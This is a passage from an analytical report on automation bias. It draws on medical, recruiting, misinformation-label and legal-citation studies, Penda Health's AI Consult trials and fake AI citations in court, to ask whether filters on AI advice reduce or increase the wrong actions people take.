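Time pressure makes checking harder. The pathologists had only ten seconds for half of the images, and on those they relied on the model more, with an average reliance score of 0.54 instead of 0.48. They did not abandon correct judgments any more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. This comparison is rough because there were only 19 such cases in each condition. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors also expected the time pressure that many clinicians face to worsen errors from automation bias.

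More time alone does not solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could consult their usual references, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists other conditions that could worsen automation bias in a real clinic, including fatigue during long shifts and financial incentives to work fast.

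The kind of advice matters too. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when it points to something the clinician can inspect, such as a spot on a scan. Checking a complete diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. The experiments fit this hypothesis fairly well. The senior residents could compare the risk estimate with a short list of findings. The mammogram readers received a grade but weren't shown what in the image supported it, and the consultants had to notice what GPT-4 had overlooked.

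When the advice was wrong, the share of cases in which people with substantial field knowledge gave a wrong final answer ranged from 11% for the senior residents to 55% for the most experienced mammogram readers. The estimate for the physicians in Pakistan was 38%. Some of these people would have been wrong without the advice, so the rates of overreliance were probably lower. Even so, the figures are too high for an organization to assume that a qualified reviewer will catch most errors. The reviewers most likely to catch them know the specific subject, can see the evidence alongside the advice, and have time to compare the two. Extension officers with a pesticide database may meet the first two conditions but lack the time.

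### Farmers who know the land but not the chemistry

None of these experiments involved farmers, so applying the results to them is an inference. Farmers know which of their fields flood, when frost usually comes and what their machinery can do, and they would probably reject a plan to spread fertilizer on waterlogged soil. But they may not know which plants a herbicide kills or which products they can safely mix.

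The pesticide dealers near Wu's farm could have corrected the advice, but he needed some knowledge of herbicides to realize that he should ask them.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite research on small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya in which strong performers benefited from an AI's advice and weak performers tended to do worse when they followed it. The stronger ones may have been better at choosing which suggestions suited their business. A farmer could judge one part of a plan well and another part poorly.

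This changes how useful a domain-knowledge filter is. In the earlier example of crude and plausible errors, the filter mostly removed mistakes that the user would have noticed. But a farmer can miss an error that is crude to an agronomist, such as the wrong herbicide for a crop. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations, 50 about products and 50 about field conditions. The farmer recognizes five of the product errors and 40 of the field errors, while an agronomist in a distant office recognizes 40 of the product errors and five of the field errors. A filter then blocks 40 of the product errors, whether or not the user would have recognized them.

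| | Farmer | Agronomist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed without the filter | 55 of 100 (55%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed with the filter | 19 of 60 (32%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Wrong actions prevented | 36 | 8 |

The farmer now accepts a smaller share of wrong advice and the agronomist a larger share, although neither has changed how they check it. A company that tested the filter only on agronomists would conclude that it prevents few wrong actions, and might remove it even though its farmers depend on it.

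## Do people check screened advice less?

The farmer and the agronomist in that example checked advice exactly as they had before the filter. In practice, people may check less once they know software has screened the advice or notice that the advice is rarely wrong. How much harm this does depends on how much wrong advice the filter removes.

### When a filter can increase wrong actions

Suppose a system produces W wrong recommendations. Without a filter, users follow a share a₀ of them. With a filter, a share m of the wrong recommendations gets through, and users follow a share a₁ of those. Then:

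wrong actions without the filter = W × a₀

wrong actions with the filter = W × m × a₁

W is the same in both lines, so the filter reduces wrong actions only if

m × a₁ < a₀

The share of remaining errors that users follow, a₁, cannot exceed 1, so m × a₁ cannot exceed m. If m is no greater than a₀, the number of wrong actions therefore cannot rise, even if users stop checking altogether. If m is greater than a₀, the number rises once a₁ exceeds a₀ ÷ m.

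In the base example, 100 of the system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and users follow half of the wrong ones, so they take 50 wrong actions. The table shows how many they would take with a strong filter and with a weak one.

| | Users still follow 50% | They follow 70% | They follow 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 60 errors (m = 0.4) | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Filter stops 20 errors (m = 0.8) | 40 | 56 | 80 |

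With no filter, users take 50 wrong actions. The strong filter leaves at most 40, so it helps even if users follow every remaining error. The weak filter helps only if users follow less than 62.5% of the remaining errors (0.5 ÷ 0.8). If they follow 70%, they take 56 wrong actions.

The condition counts wrong actions, and some do far more harm than others. Suppose the 60 errors that the strong filter stops would cost $100 each if followed, while the 40 it misses would cost $1,000 each. Without the filter, users follow half of each kind and lose $23,000. With the filter, they lose $20,000 if they still follow half of the remaining errors, but $28,000 if they follow 70%. The number of wrong actions falls from 50 to 28 while the losses grow. To allow for this, each side of the condition needs the average loss from a wrong action:

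m × a₁ × L₁ < a₀ × L₀

In this example, the average loss per wrong action is $460 without the filter (L₀) and $1,000 with it (L₁), so losses rise once users follow more than 57.5% of the remaining errors.

A filter also helps less if the errors it misses are the ones people find hardest to spot. Suppose the weak filter stops 20 crude errors out of 100. Without it, users would have followed two of those 20 and 48 (60%) of the other 80, for a total of 50 wrong actions. If the filter makes them slightly less careful, so that they follow 65% of the 80 it misses, they take 52 wrong actions.

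All of this assumes that people ask the same number of questions after the filter is added, but farmers who hear that a chatbot now screens its advice may use it more. If they follow 70% of the errors that pass the strong filter and ask twice as many questions, they take 56 wrong actions instead of 28. They may still be better off if they would otherwise have guessed the answers to the extra questions.

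### The nearest thing to a direct test

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to AI advice with or without a domain-knowledge filter and compared how often the two groups followed errors that the filter doesn't catch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots and other AI advisers that organizations offer to customers, patients or staff. None of the 18 studies in its table compared screened answers with unscreened ones.

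The review also explains why many experiments on reliance cannot show whether people check less. A user may doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the mistake, or reject it without checking. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or looked for evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested a related question, whether an LLM that looks for security flaws in code relies too much on the assurances of a code-checking program, but it had no human users.

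The closest experiment with people concerns drug alerts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 Australian students in their last two years of medical school worked through nine cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a patient's history and a list of medicines to order, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Of the nine possible prescribing errors, one was independently rated as potentially lethal and five were rated as serious. The students could look up any medicine in a standard reference.

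In three cases the software had no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

| | No alerts | Correct alert | Alerts on, but they missed the error |
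|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine prescribed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

The students prescribed the dangerous medicine much more often when alerts were running but failed to flag it than when there were no alerts. Prescribing alerts apply domain rules to a proposed action, so critics of filters would predict this pattern. If these rates held generally, alerts would have to catch more than about 41% of the errors to reduce the number of dangerous prescriptions. If the software blocked the errors it caught instead of letting students override it, it would have to catch more than about 37%.

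The experiment differs from a test of a filter on AI advice in several ways. The medicines came from a list in the case description, so the students were not judging an AI's recommendations. The false alarm may have made the results worse, because a student who had just dealt with one warning might have thought the case's problem was solved. The alerts were also wrong in half of the cases that had them, although nobody told the students this while they worked.

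Interrupting the students or giving them longer, more complicated cases had no significant effect on these errors. This is some evidence against the idea that people rely on alerts only when they are too busy to check. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, practicing prescribers also mentioned the potential to rely too much on electronic ordering systems.

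### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A filter makes a system's advice more accurate, so experiments that vary accuracy also help answer the question. The classic experiments compared systems of constant reliability with systems whose reliability changed. Dell'Acqua, who also led the study of consultants, compared better and worse AI in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview.

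The recruiters judged only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so each one had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or practically always, and were told its accuracy in their instructions. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with the AI's recommendation. The results cover the next 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

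| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | no advice given | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

These figures are estimates that adjust for differences between the recruiters. Recruiters with the better AI followed it more and spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, but about as much time as those with no AI. The clearest finding about effort is therefore that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application did not differ significantly between the groups.

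The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5), although the paper's title suggests that better AI led to worse decisions. The group with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which also took account of recruiters' confidence, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Most of the weaker AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters.

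Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which people can either make an effort to find the right answer or follow the AI. They make the effort only when the AI's signal leaves them in enough doubt. They decide correctly with a useless AI because they always make the effort, and with a perfect one because they never need to. They make mistakes when the AI is between these extremes, as most real systems are, with or without a filter.

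The follow rates in the table include the many cases in which the AI was right, so they do not show how often recruiters accepted wrong advice. Because each decision was a yes or no, the published averages allow a rough estimate of that rate, about 5% for the weaker AI and 48% for the better one. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that improving the AI led recruiters to follow more wrong advice. Per 100 applications, they followed about one of the weaker AI's 25 errors and about seven of the better AI's 15.

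That comparison is probably misleading because the two AIs made mistakes about different applicants. Recruiters without AI were wrong 28% of the time, so careful reading alone can hardly explain how recruiters with the weaker AI rejected 95% of its errors. Many of those errors must have been easy to spot. The better AI may have made fewer obvious mistakes, and a filter would also leave fewer of them.

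Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also notes that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers. The better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to these phrases more than to the difference in accuracy.

Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Using their own judgment lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. For these recruiters, more checking would have been worthwhile only if it had helped them tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones.

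### What people are told and what they see

A filter could make people follow advice more readily if a company announces that it screens the advice, or if users notice that the advice is usually right. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied both in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, showing people the same predictions while changing what they believed about the model.

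In the first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether 40 speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each, they made a prediction, saw the model's and could then revise their own. Some received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data.

People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate were more likely to switch to its answer than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them. The stated accuracy then explained only about 1% of the variation, but the effect was still significant. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

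In a second experiment, with 757 people, the effect of the model's stated accuracy depended on how accurate people had seen it to be. Those who had read a figure of 90% still switched more often than those who had read 60% after learning that the model had been right on all of the first 20 predictions. The two groups no longer differed significantly if they learned that it had been right on only 55%. Announcing that software has screened the advice may therefore have less effect on people who have found many mistakes in it.

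The third experiment is the most relevant to filters that work out of sight. Each of the 1,042 participants saw a model that was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions. The next 20 predictions were the same for everyone, and 80% were right. A better record in the first half made people switch to the model's answers more often in the second half, including its wrong answers, whether they had originally read that it was 50% or 90% accurate.

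However, Yin and colleagues measured how often people switched to the model's answer, without separately measuring how often they did so when it was wrong. People who follow a model more often, whether it is right or wrong, also gain from its right answers. The participants also couldn't look up the answer, because they were predicting whether two people would want to meet again. The experiments show that accuracy makes people more willing to follow advice, but not whether someone with a pesticide label at hand would stop reading it.

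### What a missing warning suggests

A filter that flags bad advice also affects how people see the advice it does not flag. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with political news in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines and asked how accurate each one was. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

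People found the labeled headlines less believable than a control group did, and found the unlabeled ones, including the six false ones, slightly more believable. The increase was about a third the size of the decrease for labeled headlines. Some people evidently read too much into the missing warning. Of the people the researchers asked, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabeled headlines.

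The second experiment used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. In one group, 12 of the 16 false headlines carried the stamp.

| | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| False headlines, no labels on any headline | 29.8% |
| False headlines stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
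| False headlines without a stamp, when others had one | 36.2% |

The labels still did more good than harm. People in the labeled group would have shared about 21% of all 16 false headlines, compared with 30% in the control group. If the rates in the table stayed the same, labels would have to cover about a third of the false headlines for their benefit to offset their harm. The rates would probably change with coverage, though, because participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. If fewer had been checked, a missing stamp would have been weaker evidence that a headline was true.

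Pennycook and colleagues show that this effect does not require people to be irrational. Someone who uses probability correctly should also find an unlabeled headline more believable, because some of the false ones now have labels. The same reasoning applies to a filter. Suppose a user believes that a share p of a system's advice is right and that the filter catches a share c of the wrong advice, without ever flagging right advice. The probability that unflagged advice is right is then

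p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

If 90% of the advice is right and the filter catches 60% of the errors, 95.7% of the unflagged advice is right, so the user has good reason to trust it more than unscreened advice.

The danger comes from overestimating c. A farmer who believes that the same filter catches 95% of errors will think unflagged advice is wrong about once in 180 times, when it is really wrong about once in 23. In the earlier example, it was worth calling an agronomist if the advice was wrong more than once in 160 times, so this farmer would stop calling when he should still call every time.

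Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. A third group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones, which made it clear that nobody had checked the rest. People in this group were slightly less willing than the control group to share headlines without a stamp. The warnings worked about as well as they did without the "TRUE" stamps.

Filters create a somewhat different misunderstanding. A fact-checker may not have looked at an unlabeled headline. A filter usually examines every recommendation, but only for certain kinds of error. A farmer may know that software has checked a spraying plan and wrongly assume that it checked whether the herbicide is safe for his crop. A "TRUE" stamp on the plan would make this worse. The equivalent remedy for filters would be to say which parts of the advice the software checked and which it did not.

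### Silent and visible filters

These findings suggest that people may respond differently to a filter depending on what they can see of it.

| Type of filter | What the user sees | Why the user might check less | Why the user might keep checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Only the advice that passes | The advice is seldom wrong | The user does not know about the filter |
| Visible | Corrections, and a note that the software has checked the advice | The note sounds like a guarantee | The corrections show that the AI makes mistakes |
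| Visible with stated limits | The same, with a list of what the software does not check | The user may not read the list | The list shows where errors may remain |

With a silent filter, users aren't told that the advice has been screened, so the filter should have little effect on how much new users check it. The effect would grow as they gained experience, as with the people who saw a model do well in its first 20 predictions. The filter also hides evidence that might have kept users alert, as KrishokTech does when it deletes a dose.

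A visible filter can change behavior from the first day. In Ghana, most farmers trusted advice more when they knew an officer had checked it, and a note about an automatic check might have a similar effect. Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting an AI tool as already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked. Showing people the domain knowledge behind an answer can also make them trust the answer too much. *VArify* (2026) describes a system for checking LLM answers in food science and cites a study of experts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Even these experts could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

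The warnings a visible filter displays can be wrong. In the prescribing experiment, students left out a safe medicine 64% of the time after a false alarm, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. Many apparently accepted the alert without looking up the medicine.

Stating the filter's limits is the most promising way to keep the benefits of a visible filter, but the evidence is indirect. General warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information has worked better, as in a study of three kinds of task where people detected more errors when told where the AI tended to fail.

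Wu's app had a general warning, which he never noticed. A filter that checks only doses could instead display a message beside each herbicide: "Dose checked. Safety for your crop not checked." The farmer would then know what to ask a pesticide dealer. The message could lose its effect, as frequent drug alerts do, if the same words appeared beside every recommendation. Designers could also show the rule, such as the permitted dose range, since Jain and colleagues found that evidence without a verdict helped people and did not make them worse at spotting errors.

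### A four-arm trial

Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning farmers or farm advisers to four groups. Everyone would receive 100 recommendations over several sessions, 90 right and ten wrong, as in the base example. Six of the ten errors would break a rule that the filter enforces, such as a maximum dose. The other four, such as advice to spray a permitted product in the wrong week, would break no rule.

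| Group | The six errors that break a rule | What participants see of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Appear as written | There is no filter |
| Silent filter | Appear in corrected form | Nothing |
| Visible filter | Appear in corrected form | The corrections, and a "checked" note on all advice |
| Visible filter with stated limits | Appear in corrected form | The same, and a list of what the software does not check |

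Every group would see the same four errors that break no rule, at the same points, mostly in the later sessions, after participants had formed an impression of the system. The main result would be the share of these errors that participants followed. A difference between groups could not come from one group having harder errors, which may have happened with the recruiters.

Comparing the silent filter with no filter would show the effect of experiencing cleaner advice. Comparing the visible and silent filters would show the effect of knowing about the screening and seeing the corrections. Comparing the two visible filters would show whether stating the limits helps.

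Participants would need a way to check the advice, such as product labels, a weather forecast and records for each field. The software could record which of these they opened, to distinguish people who never looked from those who looked and missed the problem. Participants should not have to answer before they see the advice, because that step may itself reduce overreliance. The fields should be simulated, so that nobody sprays a real crop on bad advice, and participants should learn about the planted errors at the end.

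The trial should also record how often people follow correct advice. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors with low trust in the simulated assistant rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when they had first chosen a different one, compared with 40% at other times. A filter that increased trust might therefore lead people to accept more advice, both good and bad. Overall accuracy might not show this change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that showing people recommendations made them more inclined to accept but did not change their performance. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

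The number of participants depends on the size of the change that researchers want to detect. For two groups, the number of decisions needed in each is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates in the two groups. With three comparisons, a 5% overall risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 2.39 and z₂ is 0.84. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 513 decisions per group.

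Each person would make four of these decisions. Someone who is careless once is likely to be careless again, so four decisions from one person provide less information than one decision from each of four people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the trial needs 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 975 from 244 people in each group.

| Rise in acceptance of the remaining errors | People per group | Total |
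|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | 244 | 976 |
| From 50% to 62.5% | 155 | 620 |
| From 50% to 70% | 58 | 232 |

The middle row shows the rise that would cancel the weak filter's benefit in the base example. Researchers would have to recruit more people than the number shown to allow for dropouts, and even more if the correlation turned out to be higher. The prescribing experiment needed only 120 people to detect a difference of 25 percentage points, partly because each student worked both with and without alerts. That design would not suit this trial, because people who have learned about a filter cannot unlearn it.

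A small trial that found no significant difference would be poor evidence that a filter is safe. With 58 people per group, a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% would usually go undetected. The researchers should report the highest acceptance rate consistent with their data, so that a company can compare it with the break-even point for its own filter. If acceptance could be as high as 65% with a visible filter, up from 50% without one, the filter would have to stop at least 23% of the errors to be sure of not increasing wrong actions. It would have to stop more if the errors it missed were the most serious ones.

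## Do the experimental findings hold in daily work?

A trial on simulated fields cannot show how farmers behave when their own crops are at stake. Most of the evidence on overreliance comes from experiments with similar limits, which can cause the results to overstate or understate overreliance in daily work.

Experiments may overstate overreliance because planted errors are usually more frequent than real ones and harm no one. Participants also tend to read invented cases, so they can't ask the patient another question.

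Experiments may also understate overreliance. People who know researchers are watching them may take more care than usual, and they have set aside time for the task, whereas a clinician may have a full waiting room. Frequent errors in the AI's advice can keep them alert too. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore exaggerate how many wrong actions people take while underestimating the share of wrong advice they follow.

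Records from daily work avoid some of these problems, but they rarely show what the person would have done without the AI. Some of the most detailed records of LLM advice come from a network of clinics in Kenya.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe after about three years of training but are not doctors. In 2019 and 2020 Penda first tried rule-based decision support, adding decision trees to its electronic records to remind clinicians what the guidelines required for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose to over 90% within a year, from a national baseline of 40%. Other quality programs ran at the same time, so the decision trees may not account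 for all of the increase. The trees also covered only a small part of what clinicians see in a day.

In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to an LLM for comment. In the first version, the clinician had to press a button to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of AI Consult rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months.

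In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of those cases (22%), partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. The acceptance rate rises to 58% if partial adoption is counted. The researchers found no patients who came to harm as a result.

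The measured rate of harmful advice can depend heavily on who reviews it. Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by that team's standards, the team would almost certainly have found some. The two groups probably judged harm differently.

The same clinicians also ignored good advice. In 547 of the 1,469 visits, the panel found a safety concern in the notes the clinician wrote before consulting the AI. The AI's advice helped remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these visits. In another 362, the AI gave helpful guidance but the clinician continued with the risky plan, so clinicians acted on about 25% of the helpful guidance. The paper reports 22%, apparently because it divides by all 547 visits.

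### How both problems can appear together

Harmful and helpful advice often required different things of clinicians, which may explain why they appeared more than twice as likely to follow the harmful advice. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by changing nothing, whereas acting on helpful guidance meant changing the plan. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits.

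Clinicians who tend to keep their first plan can appear to both overrely and underrely on AI. Suppose they keep their first plan 80% of the time, whatever the AI advises. The AI endorses a mistaken first plan in 100 cases and points out the mistake in another 100. The clinicians keep 80 mistaken plans in each group. An auditor would find that they accepted 80% of the wrong advice and rejected 80% of the right advice, although they would have made all 160 mistakes without the AI.

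This habit does not explain every case. In one visit, a clinician prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic that the AI had recommended. The re-examination also covered only the major safety concerns, about a third of the 115 harmful responses.

Clinicians' confidence may also have played a part. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians used the tool mainly for difficult or unclear cases and might skip it when a case seemed familiar. They therefore tended to ask for advice when they were least able to judge it, and to go without it when they were confident, even if wrong. Some also lost confidence in the tool after it gave advice that did not suit their clinics, such as recommending tests they could not perform, which may have made them quicker to dismiss its better suggestions.

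The sample may not represent typical use. It included only visits in which the clinician chose the longest type of response, which made up about 15% of requests over the eight months. Clinicians who wanted several paragraphs of advice may have had harder cases than those who chose a short summary.

### From a button to automatic alerts

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians would not have to decide when they needed help.

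| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI comments | When the clinician presses a button | Automatically, as the clinician completes each part of the record |
| What the clinician sees | A written response, from a short summary to several paragraphs | A green check mark, a yellow bell or a red pop-up |
| What the clinician has to do | Nothing | Acknowledge a red alert before continuing |

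Both versions left the final decision to the clinician. In the second, the LLM's instructions included a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of problems that warranted each color. This added domain knowledge, but the tool was not a filter with fixed rules because the LLM still selected the color.

Korom and colleagues studied the new version as Penda introduced it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software recorded alerts without displaying them. This let the researchers measure how often clinicians resolved the same kinds of problems without seeing an alert, which they could not have learned from ordinary records.

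At first the alerts made almost no difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red rating unresolved. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and slow software delayed many alerts. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red rating then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

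During this later period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who did not know which clinicians had used it. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study, and several of its employees co-authored it.

One risk of coaching clinicians to resolve red alerts is that they can improve their scores by following a mistaken alert, since the AI decides when a problem is resolved. Most alerts seem to have pointed to real problems, because the physicians found more errors in visits that ended with a red rating. But they also found errors in 20.5% of the diagnoses and 33.6% of the treatment plans to which the AI gave a final rating of green. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, and the figures include clinicians who never saw the ratings. Even so, a clinician who took green to mean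 the plan was correct would have missed many possible mistakes.

### The 2025 randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the second version helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and analyzed the results for 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if the patient had a problem within 14 days, such as a missed diagnosis, emergency care or a return visit for unresolved symptoms.

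Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the AI did record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

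A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

Most of those 716 decisions must have involved underreliance. Clinicians fully followed an alert in only 195 decisions, so even if all of these were unjustified, in at least 521 of the 716 the clinician followed the advice partly or not at all. Partial adherence could sometimes have been sensible, for instance if an alert recommended several steps and the patient needed only one, but the panel evidently thought it usually was not.

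The 2024 and 2025 reviews do not show that clinicians overrelied on the first version and underrelied on the second, because the reviews sampled different kinds of responses. The 2024 review covered responses that endorsed the clinician's plan as well as those that criticized it. The 2025 review covered only red alerts, which appear when the AI flags a problem. If the AI gave a bad plan a green check mark and the clinician went ahead, the 2025 review could not include the case. A review of red alerts is therefore good at finding ignored advice but will miss most cases of false reassurance. To compare the versions fairly, the panel would also have had to review a sample of green and yellow ratings.

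The underreliance also needs explaining, because clinicians must stop and acknowledge a red alert. They can still acknowledge it without acting on it, as clinicians do when they override drug alerts. The trial added no incentives for using the tool, although Penda's clinicians had received coaching during the earlier rollout.

### A pre-consultation chatbot in China

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, checked for signs that physicians in two Chinese hospitals were copying an AI's conclusions. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the consultation. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and recommended tests, which physicians spent an average of 15 seconds reading. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who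 had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

Tao and colleagues trained software to distinguish notes physicians wrote with the chatbot's report from notes they wrote without it, using a sample of 876. The software did not do significantly better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that physicians recorded. They take this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's output.

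The hospitals showed the report on the patient's phone, so physicians could not paste it into the medical record, whereas the second version of AI Consult let clinicians copy suggestions into their notes. Having to write out the diagnosis might encourage a physician to think about it, but the trial did not compare the two arrangements.

The reports could have influenced physicians even if the notes were similar. A physician can accept a wrong diagnosis and record it in his own words, and software that looks for general differences between notes might miss a few such cases. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the physicians' in about two thirds of the sampled cases, which could mean that both were right or that the physician had accepted the suggestion. Many other notes were blank. Of the 72 physicians who found the reports useful for decisions, 63 valued the suggested diagnoses, so the reports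 probably influenced their thinking. The trial did not measure how physicians responded to wrong suggestions.

### False citations in court

A lawyer can check a citation more easily than a physician can check a diagnosis, because the cited decision either exists or does not. Yet people keep citing AI-invented cases in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

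The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions, since the published totals imply that he added about 230 cases from before 2026 after 2025 had ended. But if the decline is real, it is encouraging, because lawyers are using AI more. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

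Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often use AI because they can't get a lawyer, but professionals account for a large share. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers and 885 involving people without a lawyer in October 2026.

The database, like the collection of AI incident reports, cannot show how often people accept wrong advice, because it leaves out invented cases that lawyers deleted before filing and those that nobody noticed. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

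### When the cited cases are real

One remedy is to have the AI retrieve real cases from a legal database before it answers. This makes invented cases less likely, but the AI can still misdescribe what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools of this kind gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Current versions may do better.

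The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how such errors can reach a court. A lawyer appealing his client's sentence had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. He then spent six hours working on the tool's draft. The brief cited real authorities but attributed three fake quotations to them. It also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence.

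A filter that checked only whether each case existed would have passed this brief. One that compared every quotation with its source would have caught the three false quotations. The misstated rulings would have been harder to catch, because the software would have had to work out what each court decided and compare that with the brief.

The mistakes occurred even though the lawyer had practiced for 40 years, had access to the original decisions and was professionally responsible for every citation. He admitted that he had not checked the draft properly and was unfamiliar with the program. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

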